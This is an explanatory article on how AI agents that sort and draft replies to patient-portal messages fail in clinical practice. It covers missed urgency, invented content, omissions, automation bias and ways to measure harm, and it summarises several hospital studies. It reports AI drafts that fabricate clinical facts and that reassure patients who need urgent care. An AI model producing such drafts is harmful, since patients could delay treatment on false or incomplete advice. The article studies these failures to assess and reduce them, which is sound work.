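# How AI inbox agents fail in clinical practice, and which failures harm patients most

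## What does an AI inbox agent do?

An AI inbox agent is software, built on a language model, that handles the messages patients send to their doctors and nurses. It sorts messages, drafts replies, or prepares actions such as prescription refills. Patients write through a patient portal, a secure website or app where they can also read their medical records. Nearly 90% of US health systems have a portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians answer from an inbox inside the electronic health record, the software that holds the patient's chart.

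*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that most live trials of AI drafting have taken place in the record software of one American company, Epic. Epic announced a pilot in April 2023. By late 2025, the American Society of Nephrology's statement *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* described broad rollouts at many health systems, which wanted help with a growing number of messages.

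Suppose a 52-year-old woman writes to her primary care practice on a Friday afternoon. Her left calf has been swollen since yesterday and aches when she walks, and she wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen with her other tablets. She attaches a photograph but doesn't mention that she had knee surgery at another hospital twelve days ago. A swollen, painful calf after surgery may mean a deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a leg vein, part of which can break off and block an artery in the lung. She needs a clinical assessment that day. The patient is invented, but hospitals have described the steps her message would go through.

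### From the portal to the pool

Software may help a patient write her message before she sends it. On April 1, 2026, Vanderbilt Health began introducing an assistant that asks the patient a few follow-up questions, then drafts a fuller message that she can edit, send or ignore. A question about recent operations could prompt her to mention one she had left out.

After she sends the message, a classifier assigns it a category. The University Medical Center Groningen, a Dutch hospital that uses Epic, used a small language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to sort messages into four categories: general, results, medications and paperwork. Patients there also chose a category themselves, and *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) does not explain how the two choices were combined. The category determines which instructions and, in some systems, which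 chart data are used to draft the reply. The calf message could reasonably be classified under medications.

The next step is to route the message. In the conference talk *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (2026), Snider, a director at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, said that Emory handles about 16,500 inbox messages a day, about 8,000 of which are patients' requests for medical advice. Each message goes to the department where the patient last saw a connected clinician, and each department has one clinical and one administrative shared inbox. Emory's classifier now has 16 categories, including advice request, medication, results and scheduling, and can assign several to one message. A separate model labels urgent messages, and it labeled about 3% of the advice requests as urgent.

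Emory found that sorting messages into categories changed little by itself. Efficiency improved when the software also moved administrative messages straight to the administrative pool. In a 2025 pilot on two neurology floors, monthly volume rose by 72% and 94% in the administrative pools and fell by 9% and 12% in the clinical pools. But the share of clinical-pool messages that staff handled within 24 hours fell on both floors, from 75% to 64% on one. Snider explains that the easy messages had left the pool and the rest often needed a phone call. This is plausible, but the pilot did not test it. Emory also credits AI with cutting the average life of a message from 6.55 days in December 2023 to 2.54 in December 2025. Most of that drop came by December 2024, about three months after drafting went live. By then Emory had reorganised primary care messaging and enforced its refill protocols, so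 the AI's share of the improvement is unclear.

### What the language model receives

A language model is a program that takes text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers that developers adjusted by training the model, first on a very large body of text and then on examples of instructions and good answers.

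A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. If z is the model's raw score for a token and T is the temperature, the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. When T is close to 0, the model picks the top-scoring token nearly every time. When T is 1, it draws from the probabilities given by the unscaled scores. Groningen generated its drafts at 0. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that at UW Health in Wisconsin, Epic had fixed the temperature at 1 and capped the output at 500 tokens. The same message could therefore produce two different drafts in Wisconsin, while in Groningen it would produce much the same draft each time, including any mistake in it.

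The model can't look anything up, including the patient's chart, and it retains nothing from earlier exchanges unless the record software supplies them again. The software therefore assembles a prompt, a block of text that contains instructions, the patient's message and selected data from her chart. If the software leaves something about the patient out of the prompt, the model writes the draft without it.

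Hospitals differ in what they put in the prompt. Groningen's prompts contained items such as name, age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. Afshar and colleagues describe a prompt that also included the most recent clinical note. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) studied a pilot in which the prompt included recent test results for a message about results, and the active medication list for a refill request. For the calf message, the prompt would probably list the tablets. It would mention the knee operation only if a note from the other hospital had reached this chart and the software had selected it.

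The agent probably does not see attached photographs either. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts with those of two in-house systems at Mayo Clinic, and excluded messages that depended on attached images or on earlier correspondence the models could not reach. In the in-house systems, one model first searched the hospital record and the radiation oncology database for relevant facts, and a second model used them to write the reply. Six clinicians, who did not know which system had written each draft, rated 51 sets of drafts on a five-point scale. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, and the in-house drafts averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. The study cannot show how much of the gap came from fuller chart data, because the systems also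 differed in models and instructions. The search did not prevent every error. All three systems recommended a blood test every six months for one man with prostate cancer, which was wrong in his case.

The draft depends as much on the instructions as on the data. Emory instructed the model to write as an experienced clinician who knows the patient well, to answer questions about symptoms very briefly, and to leave three asterisks where the clinician should add something. Since May 2025, Emory has built its prompts from short snippets of instructions or chart data, which the software adds according to the message's categories. For a message about changing a drug after a blood test, the software adds the snippets for both medication and results.

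After Emory moved to GPT-5.1, drafts began to include extra advice about what to do if symptoms got worse. In April 2026, a new snippet instructed the model to leave out precautionary advice on urgent or emergency care unless another instruction asked for it. There is a case for this, since patients soon stop noticing a warning that ends every reply. But the woman with the swollen calf should be warned about chest pain and breathlessness, and drafts now leave out such warnings by default.

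Prompts also contain prohibitions. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a portal assistant for test results that Epic and UC San Diego tested. Its prompt included the words "never invent or assume results not present in the data". Because this prohibition is only text in the prompt, it makes an invented result less likely but cannot rule one out. How well it worked in this test is unknown, because the team neither logged the assistant's answers nor reviewed them systematically for errors.

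### From the draft to the chart

The agent might draft a reply that expresses sympathy about the calf, warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, suggests resting with the leg up and offers a visit next week. The reply would be courteous and fluent, and its warning about ibuprofen would be correct.

A nurse or doctor opens the message and sees the draft with it. In Groningen, clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank reply, but the software did not let them send the draft directly. NYU Langone also let clinicians use their usual reply screen, and they used the drafts only about 20% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Most organisations require a clinician to review the draft before sending, as TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* (2026) notes. Groningen's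 hospital treated the tool as outside European medical device law, reasoning that it has no medical purpose, gives no decision support, and always has its output reviewed by a clinician.

Under Emory's policy, staff should not use this draft. If a message mentions symptoms that need further investigation, they must open a telephone triage encounter and try to call the patient. They write to her only if they cannot reach her, with a brief message asking her to call back or take emergency action. The policy protects the woman with the calf symptoms only if whoever opens her message recognises that it needs a phone call, and having a tidy answer about ibuprofen already on the screen may make that less likely.

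The reply goes out in the clinician's name. UW Health told patients in general terms that AI may help with drafts but did not label individual messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample draft from UC San Diego that ends with a statement that software generated part of the message and a named person reviewed and edited it. As printed, the draft contained this statement before anyone had reviewed the message.

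The sent message then stays in the record, where later software can use it. Emmie, Epic's assistant for patients, draws its answers from visit notes, test results and prior communications (*Community Health Network launches Epic's Emmie in MyChart*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), so a mistake the clinician misses can become source material for a later answer.

### Sorting, drafting and acting

One product often does all of these jobs, but an error has different effects in each. A sorting error changes who sees a message and how soon. A drafting error gives a clinician incorrect text, which they can still delete. An action error changes, for example, a booking or a refill, and whether anyone checks first depends on how the hospital has set up the agent.

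Epic sells tools for all three. Its sorting tools are the categories and urgency labels that Emory uses. Its drafting tool for patient messages is called In Basket Augmented Response Technology, or ART, and Epic now also uses the name Art for its whole range of AI tools for clinicians. Art also drafts comments on test results. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, announced in September that Art had helped its staff write over 55,000 messages to patients, saving an average of nine seconds on each comment that began from a draft. That comes to at most 138 hours across the whole system. Hackensack Meridian Health's *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026) describes a lighter form of drafting, in which the tool rewords text that a clinician has already written.

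Acting is the newest of the three. Patients of Ochsner Health in New Orleans have used Emmie to reschedule more than 14,900 appointments, a figure that Becker's Hospital Review repeats without independently checking it. Ask Emmie, a conversational version, also answers questions about symptoms, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026). In October 2026, Epic launched Connectors, which let its agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*).

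Epic (2026) claims that more than 85% of its customers use its AI. The figure covers any Epic AI tool, including those for billing and visit notes, so it does not measure how many hospitals let software draft replies to patients.

A second vendor, athenahealth, sells record software to outpatient practices and has focused on sorting and acting. athenahealth's *New athenaOne features arrive in Spring 2026 release* (2026) describes AI that moves advertisements and spam faxes out of the clinical inbox. By April the company had begun rolling out assistants that answer basic questions and book visits by text or voice, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Athenahealth Adding Agentic AI Patient Engagement Features* (2026). Hughes (2026) reported that the company had promised two more tools for the second half of 2026, a portal assistant that explains records to patients and a scheduler that turns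 a plain-language request into an appointment type, a clinician and a time. If the woman with the calf typed her request into such a scheduler, its choice of time slot would be a judgement about urgency.

### Five ways to fail

Missed urgency occurs when a draft or sorting decision treats a message that needs prompt care as routine, as the reply about ibuprofen does. Fabricated content is any statement about the patient, the record, medicine or a promised action that nothing available to the agent supports, such as saying that last month's scan of her leg was clear when she had no scan. Sensitive messages, such as those about suicide, abuse, grief, a serious result or a confidential matter, are ones where a poor reply can do harm even if every fact in it is right. Clinician review weakens through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less checking than one's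 own work, and through review erosion, a decline over time in how carefully clinicians check drafts. Volume masking occurs when large message counts and good averages hide rare serious failures or a growing workload. Emory receives 8,000 requests for advice a day, so one mishandled message about a calf would not show up in the monthly figures.

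## How can the harm of a bad draft be measured?

The five failures are hard to rank because they differ in how often they happen and how much harm they can do. A draft that gives the wrong closing time for the clinic might be common and cause a wasted trip, while the reply about ibuprofen might be rare but could kill the woman with the swollen calf. A fair comparison needs four measures for each fault. Severity is how badly the fault could hurt the patient. Frequency is how often it occurs in drafts. Detectability is how likely a clinician is to notice it before sending the reply. Reach is whether it gets into a sent message and whether the patient then acts, or fails to act, because of it.

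### Grading severity

Safety researchers grade severity on ordered scales. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US government, has one for harm that has already happened. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) uses a version adapted to harm that an error could cause. Level 0 is no potential for harm, 1 is distress or inconvenience, 2 is a need for additional treatment, 3 is temporary injury, 4 to 6 are lasting injuries, and 7 is death. The definitions of levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong bodily or psychological injury, so two careful raters could easily choose differently between them.

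A second scale comes from NCC MERP (2022), a US council on medication errors. The council defines harm as impairment of the body's physical, emotional or psychological function or structure, or pain that results from it, so a cruelly worded reply can count. The scale has nine categories, A to I, where A is a situation that could lead to an error. Categories B to D are errors without harm, E to H are errors with harm, and I is an error that may have contributed to a death. Category B errors don't reach the patient, unlike those in C.

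The two scales can give very different grades to the same draft. If a nurse deletes the reply about ibuprofen and calls the woman instead, the error falls in category B because it never reached her. On the adapted AHRQ scale, the draft could still score 7, since a patient who trusted it might have stayed at home with a clot. The first grade is based on observed harm and the second on a judgement of potential harm. Nearly all research on drafts uses such judgements.

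The draft's statement about ibuprofen is true, but the draft leaves out "come in today." The *NCC MERP Index for Categorizing Medication Errors*, as reproduced in the US Indian Health Service manual, notes that an error of omission does reach the patient. If the nurse sends the draft, the omission therefore counts in the same way as a false statement. The final category would still depend on luck, because the same text would have done no harm if the patient had only pulled a calf muscle.

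### Failure mode and effects analysis

Hospitals already rank possible failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method adopted from the aerospace and car industries. A team from several professions picks a risky process, draws it as a flowchart, and lists what could go wrong at each step, why, and with what effect. For an inbox agent, the flowchart would run from the portal to the sent reply. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and detectability, with higher detectability scores for failures that are harder to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

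Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) argued in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that multiplying the severity, probability and detectability scores is invalid because the scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and some of them, such as 60 and 72, arise from 24 different combinations of scores. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability has a product of 192, as does one scored 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to the severity of each raises the first product to 256 but the second to only 216, even though the second failure was already more severe.

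The same thing could happen with drafts. Suppose a team scores the missed clot 9 for severity, 2 for probability and 8 for detectability, because the draft reads well. It scores the wrong closing time 2, 9 and 8, the last because no clinician checks closing times. Each set of scores multiplies to 144, so the hospital would treat the two failures as equal priorities. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (2025) still ranks failures in digital health systems by this product.

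A list of possible failures can also be incomplete. Shebl and colleagues had two teams, in two English teaching hospitals, list the ways the use of two antibiotics could go wrong, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. People seem to think of wrong actions more readily than missing ones, so anyone listing the faults of drafts from memory may overlook omissions. The teams also scored most failures between 5 and 7 for severity, while staff who reported similar incidents had graded them as causing minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have assumed the worst outcome, and clinicians who rate the potential harm of a draft may well do the same.

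FMEA is still a good way to find the steps where a message can go wrong. To put the failures in order, it's better to replace the ranks with quantities that someone could in principle count.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is how often a fault reaches and affects patients, multiplied by how severe its effect is. For one type of fault it can be written as

H = N × e × u × m × a × s

where

- N is the number of drafts the agent writes
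- e is the share of drafts that contain the fault
- u is the share of those faulty drafts that clinicians use
- m is the miss rate, the share of the faulty drafts in use that go out with the fault still in them
- a is the chance that a faulty message, once sent, affects what happens to the patient
- s is a weight for the severity of that effect.

In a hypothetical health system, an agent writes 100,000 drafts, and 0.1% of them, or 100, contain a serious fault. If clinicians use 20 of those 100 drafts and miss the fault in 67% of the ones they use, about 13 faulty messages go out. If one in ten of these messages affects a patient, one or two people would be worse off. Only the last term, s, measures how badly they are harmed.

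All of these inputs are assumptions, some better grounded than others, and nobody has measured a. The 20% fits early use, since Hu and colleagues list live pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. At UW Health, the site of the 17.5% pilot, use rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. At that rate, the example would give 24 faulty messages instead of 13. The 67% is only a plausible figure for now, to be tested later against a simulation in which researchers planted errors in drafts.

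Filling in the formula with averages from different studies can give the wrong result, because the terms depend on one another. The multiplication is exact only if each term is measured among the cases left over from the one before. For example, u should be the share of faulty drafts that clinicians use, but published pilots report the share of all drafts that they use. The 20% figure is too high if clinicians discard faulty drafts more often than good ones, but it may be too low if the fault is an omission that leaves the draft reading smoothly and makes it shorter and quicker to send.

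The miss rate probably also rises as faults become rarer, because people have little reason to check a tool that is nearly always right. Suppose a better model halves the fault rate in the example, but clinicians check less carefully and miss 90% of faults instead of 67%. The number of faulty messages sent would fall from 13 to 9, whereas it would have fallen below 7 if the miss rate had stayed at 67%. How severe a fault is can also be related to how easily clinicians detect it. A wildly wrong drug dose and a missing instruction to come in today are both dangerous, but the omission is harder to notice because nothing on the screen points to it. An average miss rate across both would understate the harm done by the omission.

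A draft can also cause harm even if the doctor doesn't use it. She might read the reply about ibuprofen, decide it's too long and write her own, but keep the draft's assumption that the question is about tablets. The formula counts this as a discarded draft.

The severity weight brings back part of the objection to FMEA, since someone has to decide how many wasted trips equal one death. Suppose one fault inconveniences 100 patients and another kills two. With the AHRQ levels as weights, the first scores 100 × 1 = 100 and the second 2 × 7 = 14, so the inconvenience looks about seven times worse. If death has a weight of 1,000 instead, the second scores 2,000 and the order reverses. The choice of weight is a value judgement, so no experiment can settle it. A ranking should show how many patients each fault affects at each level of severity, and it is most trustworthy where the order stays the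 same under any sensible weights.

A mis-sorted message needs a different chain, because the delay can hurt the patient even if the draft is perfect or doesn't exist. The expected harm is the number of truly urgent messages multiplied by the share sorted as routine, the chance that nobody opens the message soon enough, the chance that the delay affects the patient, and the severity weight. The chain leaves out u and m because no clinician has had the chance to review anything. A nurse who opens the calf message on Monday may recognise the danger at once but still be three days late. If 1% of 100,000 messages are urgent, the software sorts 5% of those as routine, and staff open half of the mis-sorted messages too late, 25 patients wait too long.

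### The Mass General Brigham study

In Boston, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to grade drafts by severity in *The effect of using a large language model*. They had GPT-4 invent 100 patients with cancer, each with a question about a symptom. An oncologist edited the cases to make them realistic, and GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send, without being told the source. Each physician handled 26 cases, which gave 156 ratings, with 56 cases rated twice and 44 once.

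The physicians found the drafts acceptable without editing 58% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. They judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one more (0.6%). The research group's page, Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, gives the combined figure of 7.7%. These percentages are shares of ratings, not of drafts, and the sample is small, so a simple 95% confidence interval around 12 in 156 runs from about 4% to 13%.

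Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to make the urgency clear to the patient, but contained no false medical information. Drafts averaged 169 words, compared with 34 for the physicians' own replies. They offered more education and self-care advice but were less likely to tell the patient to come in.

After physicians edited the drafts, the replies averaged 160 words and were still much closer in content to the drafts than to the manual replies. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign of automation bias and of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion. They also used Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement) to measure how closely two physicians answering the same message agreed in content. It was 0.10 for manual replies and 0.52 for edited drafts. Greater consistency may be good for patients, but if the draft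 is wrong, both physicians can repeat its error.

The 7.7% reflects physicians' ratings of the harm a draft could do if nobody edited it. Every case in the study was a symptom question from a patient with cancer, whereas a real inbox is full of refill requests and forms. The model also dates from 2023 and saw no real chart, so the figure can't simply be applied to AI drafts in general, as it sometimes is. Doing so would replace the 0.1% in the formula and give about 1,030 faulty messages per 100,000 drafts. The kind of error the physicians found has held up better than the figure.

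### Omissions and false statements

Newer studies grade severity more carefully, and several count missing content separately from false content. Omissions are harder to detect because they leave the clinician no statement to check against the chart. Few of these studies are about portal drafts, so their percentages can't be applied directly to those drafts.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency department visits. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at UC Davis check 356 visit notes that software had drafted from recorded conversations, and rate each error from 0 to 5. *First, do NOHARM*, by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), presents the most demanding test, a benchmark of 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For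 each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The main analysis in the current version covers 24 AI systems, with tests up to June 2026.

| Study | Omissions | False or wrong content | Potential for serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 47% of summaries | Invented content in 42%, inaccuracies in 10% | 3 errors at level 4 or above, out of 7 |
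| Taylor and colleagues | 18% of notes | Invented content in 11.5%, misplaced or misattributed content in 9.3% | 5.3% of notes had an error rated 4 or 5, out of 5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Over 80% of severe errors | Under 20% of severe errors (wrong actions recommended) | 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system |

Omissions were the most common type of error in all three studies, but it is less clear whether an omission is also more harmful, on average, than an invented statement. At UC Davis, physicians rated 7 of 64 omissions (11%) and 9 of 41 invented statements (22%) as serious risks. In the emergency summaries, omissions had the higher average harm score, at 0.67 compared with 0.42 for inventions. This second comparison is shaky because one physician assigned all the scores, and because many of the inventions arose when GPT-4 filled gaps where the researchers had blacked out parts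 of the notes for privacy. These inventions included the worst-rated error in the study, which gave a stroke as the likely cause of vertigo in a patient who had a migraine.

The number of omissions counted also depends on how much a complete answer is expected to contain. Wu and colleagues compared each answer with a list of everything a thorough specialist would recommend, and their automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the text only implied it. A short, sensible portal reply would fail by that standard. Their result is best taken as strong evidence that omissions can be dangerous, but weaker evidence of how often they occur in drafts. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built an error taxonomy specifically for portal drafts in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*.

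Small choices in scoring can hide a dangerous error or multiply the number of answers flagged as harmful. Taylor and colleagues gave each note up to one point for each of four error types, and took off 0.2 for every level of severity. A note with a single error at level 5, the potential for serious and imminent harm, scores 3.0 out of 4, while a note with three different types of error at level 2 scores worse, at 2.8. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions* (2026), three raters scored answers by three chatbots to 30 questions about recovery from back surgery. Counting a low score from any one rater as potential harm flagged 2 of the 90 answers. Using an average safety score of 3 or less as the cutoff flagged 6, and the extra four were other chatbots' answers to the same two questions about wound care.

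### What clinicians write unaided

Clinicians make mistakes in messages too, so the harm that an agent adds is the harm from its drafts minus the harm that would have happened without them. If the clinician would have made the same mistake alone in 4 of the 13 faulty messages in the example, the agent added nine. If 15 of the other drafts in use also contained a warning that the patient needed and the clinician would have left out, the agent could be doing more good than harm. This is plausible because GPT-4's drafts in the Boston study were more likely than the physicians' own replies to say what to do if things got worse.

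*Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, a study at NYU Langone, came closest to directly comparing AI and human replies to real patient messages. In the autumn of 2023, 16 primary care physicians made 344 reviews of replies without knowing whether software or staff had written them. Of these reviews, 175 were of drafts that Epic's tool had produced in the background, before any clinician could see them, and 169 were of replies that doctors, nurses and front-desk staff had sent. The reviewers would have used 69% of the AI replies and 65% of the human ones as a starting point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the two about equally for information and the AI replies somewhat higher for communication.

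Physicians judged about a third of their colleagues' sent replies not worth starting from, a baseline missing from any study that reports only the faults of AI drafts. Human and AI replies also had different faults. Among replies with poor information, reviewers called 24 of 39 human replies incomplete, compared with 11 of 33 AI replies. They more often found the AI replies irrelevant, and some criticized the AI as insensitive to clinical urgency. An AI reply to the calf message could therefore be more complete than a nurse's and still miss the most important sentence.

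The comparison is limited as a measure of harm because reviewers rated the quality and usability of replies, but not the severity of errors. The researchers also left out about a third of the messages they screened, because a reviewer could not judge the reply without outside information such as test results or drug names. Those are the messages in which a draft can contradict the chart. The 16 reviewers, volunteers from a mailing list of 1,189, also hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on usability was 0.012, on a measure where 0 means that two ratings of the same reply are no more alike than ratings of different replies. One physician's rating is therefore very weak evidence about a draft, which is a reason to prefer studies with several raters per item and a strict rule for calling an error severe.

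The harm of a bad draft should also be compared with the harm of no answer. Wu and colleagues calculated that ignoring the doctor's question would risk severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than any AI system they tested. They also ran a randomized study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans with access to AI than with conventional resources alone. Inbox drafting differs from what they studied, because their cases were hard questions put to specialists, and the physicians chose what to ask the AI, whereas an inbox agent shows them a draft they didn't request. Still, if drafting gets an answer to a patient on Friday who would otherwise have waited until Tuesday, that benefit should be weighed against the harm of bad drafts.

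### The record of observed harm

All these figures describe potential harm or the quality of text. None of the rating studies followed patients to see whether a faulty reply injured them. Cao and colleagues found newer models well ahead of Epic's drafts in a 2026 comparison at Mayo Clinic, but they state that they did not measure patient outcomes or establish clinical safety.

Literature reviews have the same gap. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) concludes that direct evidence is lacking on the consequences of incorrect AI advice, including delayed treatment, misused medication, hospital admission and death. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) included ten studies, none of them a randomized trial, which mainly measured empathy, clarity, satisfaction and trust. The review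 was very unlikely to find an injury because it required a communication outcome and excluded case reports, the usual way to describe what happened to one patient.

Published research therefore gives no rate of observed harm for AI-drafted replies, but the rate may not be zero. An injury would be more likely to appear in a hospital's incident database, a safety-event report or a court case than in these studies and reviews, which don't show whether such records already contain one. Even there, an injury caused by an AI draft could be hard to recognise, because the reply goes out under a clinician's name and some hospitals do not label individual messages as AI-drafted. For example, someone investigating why the woman with the calf pain stayed at home would find a message about ibuprofen signed by a nurse.

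## When does the agent miss something urgent?

An inbox agent can miss an urgent problem either by drafting a reply that reassures the patient or answers only what she asked, or by sorting her message into a queue that nobody opens in time.

Both errors can affect the same message, because the sorting model and the drafting model use the same text. If the wording of the message about the swollen calf leads one model to treat it as a question about tablets, it will probably mislead the other too. In the Boston study, misjudged urgency accounted for most of GPT-4's dangerous drafts.

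### Questions missing from the draft

A 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. An AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant, which might explain the nausea and change which medicines were safe. The example comes from *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a Dartmouth news release about a study of how closely AI drafts match what clinicians write.

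Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected 146,000 exchanges from a rural US health system, each pairing a message from one of 10,105 patients with a clinician's reply. They used 144,000 of these to train models, but the test used only 700 messages. For 300 real messages, they kept the reply the clinician had sent at the time. Four paid nurses wrote new replies to another 300, and a primary care doctor answered 100 partly synthetic ones. Three small models that can run on a hospital's own servers drafted replies to all 700. For privacy reasons, the health system did not allow Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-OSS on live messages, although the release describes the portal itself as using AI. Those three models drafted replies only to the partly synthetic messages.

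A separate language model compared each draft with the clinician's reply and counted the sentences the clinician would have to add or delete. The team used these counts to calculate a score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep and R is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. To measure how often each kind of reply contained a question, another model labeled every sentence by theme, such as empathy, questions about symptoms or medical assessment. The figures for models are averages over the three small models and all three sets of messages.

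| Who or what wrote the reply | Asked about symptoms | Asked about medication |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, in replies they actually sent | 5% | 2% |
| Nurses, told to imagine unlimited time | 23% | 9% |
| Doctor answering synthetic messages | 79% | 79% |
| Models told only to reply as the patient's doctor | 2% | 5% |
| Models trained on the 144,000 real replies | 2% | 2% |
| Models with a list of themes in the prompt | 26% | 13% |
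| Models trained to prefer replies rich in the themes | 29% | 20% |

Averaged over the three sets of messages, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, compared with 2% for models with the plain instruction. Most of that gap comes from the nurses and the doctor, who typed their replies into a form with a separate box for each theme. People are more likely to ask about symptoms when the form has a box for it. Busy clinicians asked in only 5% of the replies they sent, perhaps because they knew the patient or preferred to phone, so the models were slightly less likely to ask than clinicians in everyday practice.

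The drafts were much more likely than clinicians' replies to give an opinion. With the plain instruction, 89% of drafts contained a medical assessment and 82% a treatment plan, compared with 38% and 27% of the replies clinicians actually sent. A draft that explains the nausea and suggests a change of diet may persuade the patient that her problem has an answer. A reply with neither a question nor an opinion, such as "please call us to book a visit", doesn't give that impression.

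Training on past replies did not make the models include more symptom questions, because the past replies rarely included any. A hospital that tunes an agent on its own archive would probably get the same result. Adding a few lines to the prompt to list the themes raised the rate of symptom questions from 2% to 26%.

Seegmiller and colleagues adapted models to themes that all clinicians shared, which raised the models' agreement with clinicians by 33%. With those themes in its prompt, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, might save 26% of editing compared with writing from scratch. Without them, it scored 23%. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another scored 24%, so a drafting tool that ignores individual habits may have little room left to improve. The team therefore recommends adapting models to each clinician but did not test it, so the paper does not support the news release's claim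 that adaptation to individual physicians improved accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%.

None of these scores measures safety. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) points out that the release did not report patient outcomes or adverse events. The method also counts every missing sentence equally, so leaving out a thank-you lowers a draft's score as much as leaving out the question about pregnancy.

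A draft that asks the patient a question can still miss the main clinical problem. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) analyzed 201 drafts that Epic's tool had written for primary care messages at Ohio State. Two physicians marked the strengths and limitations of each draft. Of the 201 drafts, 139 answered general messages, meaning anything other than requests for paperwork, letters, medications or test results. The physicians marked information gathering as a limitation in 37.4% of these 139 drafts and as a strength in 30.2%, and they could mark it as both in the same draft. A limitation here meant that a question was redundant or out of place, such as one about a side issue instead of the main problem.

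In 18.7% of the general drafts, the next step was inappropriate or came too soon. One draft agreed to a patient's request for a blood test, although the doctor should have taken more history first. The drafts came from GPT-3.5, an old model, and the physicians did not grade how dangerous each fault was. The percentages therefore measure poor questioning, which can result in missed urgency, among other problems.

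### Emergencies in a consumer tool

Tests of consumer chatbots come closer to measuring urgency itself. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public with no clinician in between. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the tool at Mount Sinai in New York. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. This produced 960 responses.

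Three physicians chose the correct advice for each case from a four-step scale, and ChatGPT Health had to choose from the same scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In clear emergencies, 33 of its 64 responses (52%) under-triaged the patient, meaning that they gave less urgent advice than the case needed. It also advised seeing a doctor for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, so its errors at both ends of the scale were toward the middle.

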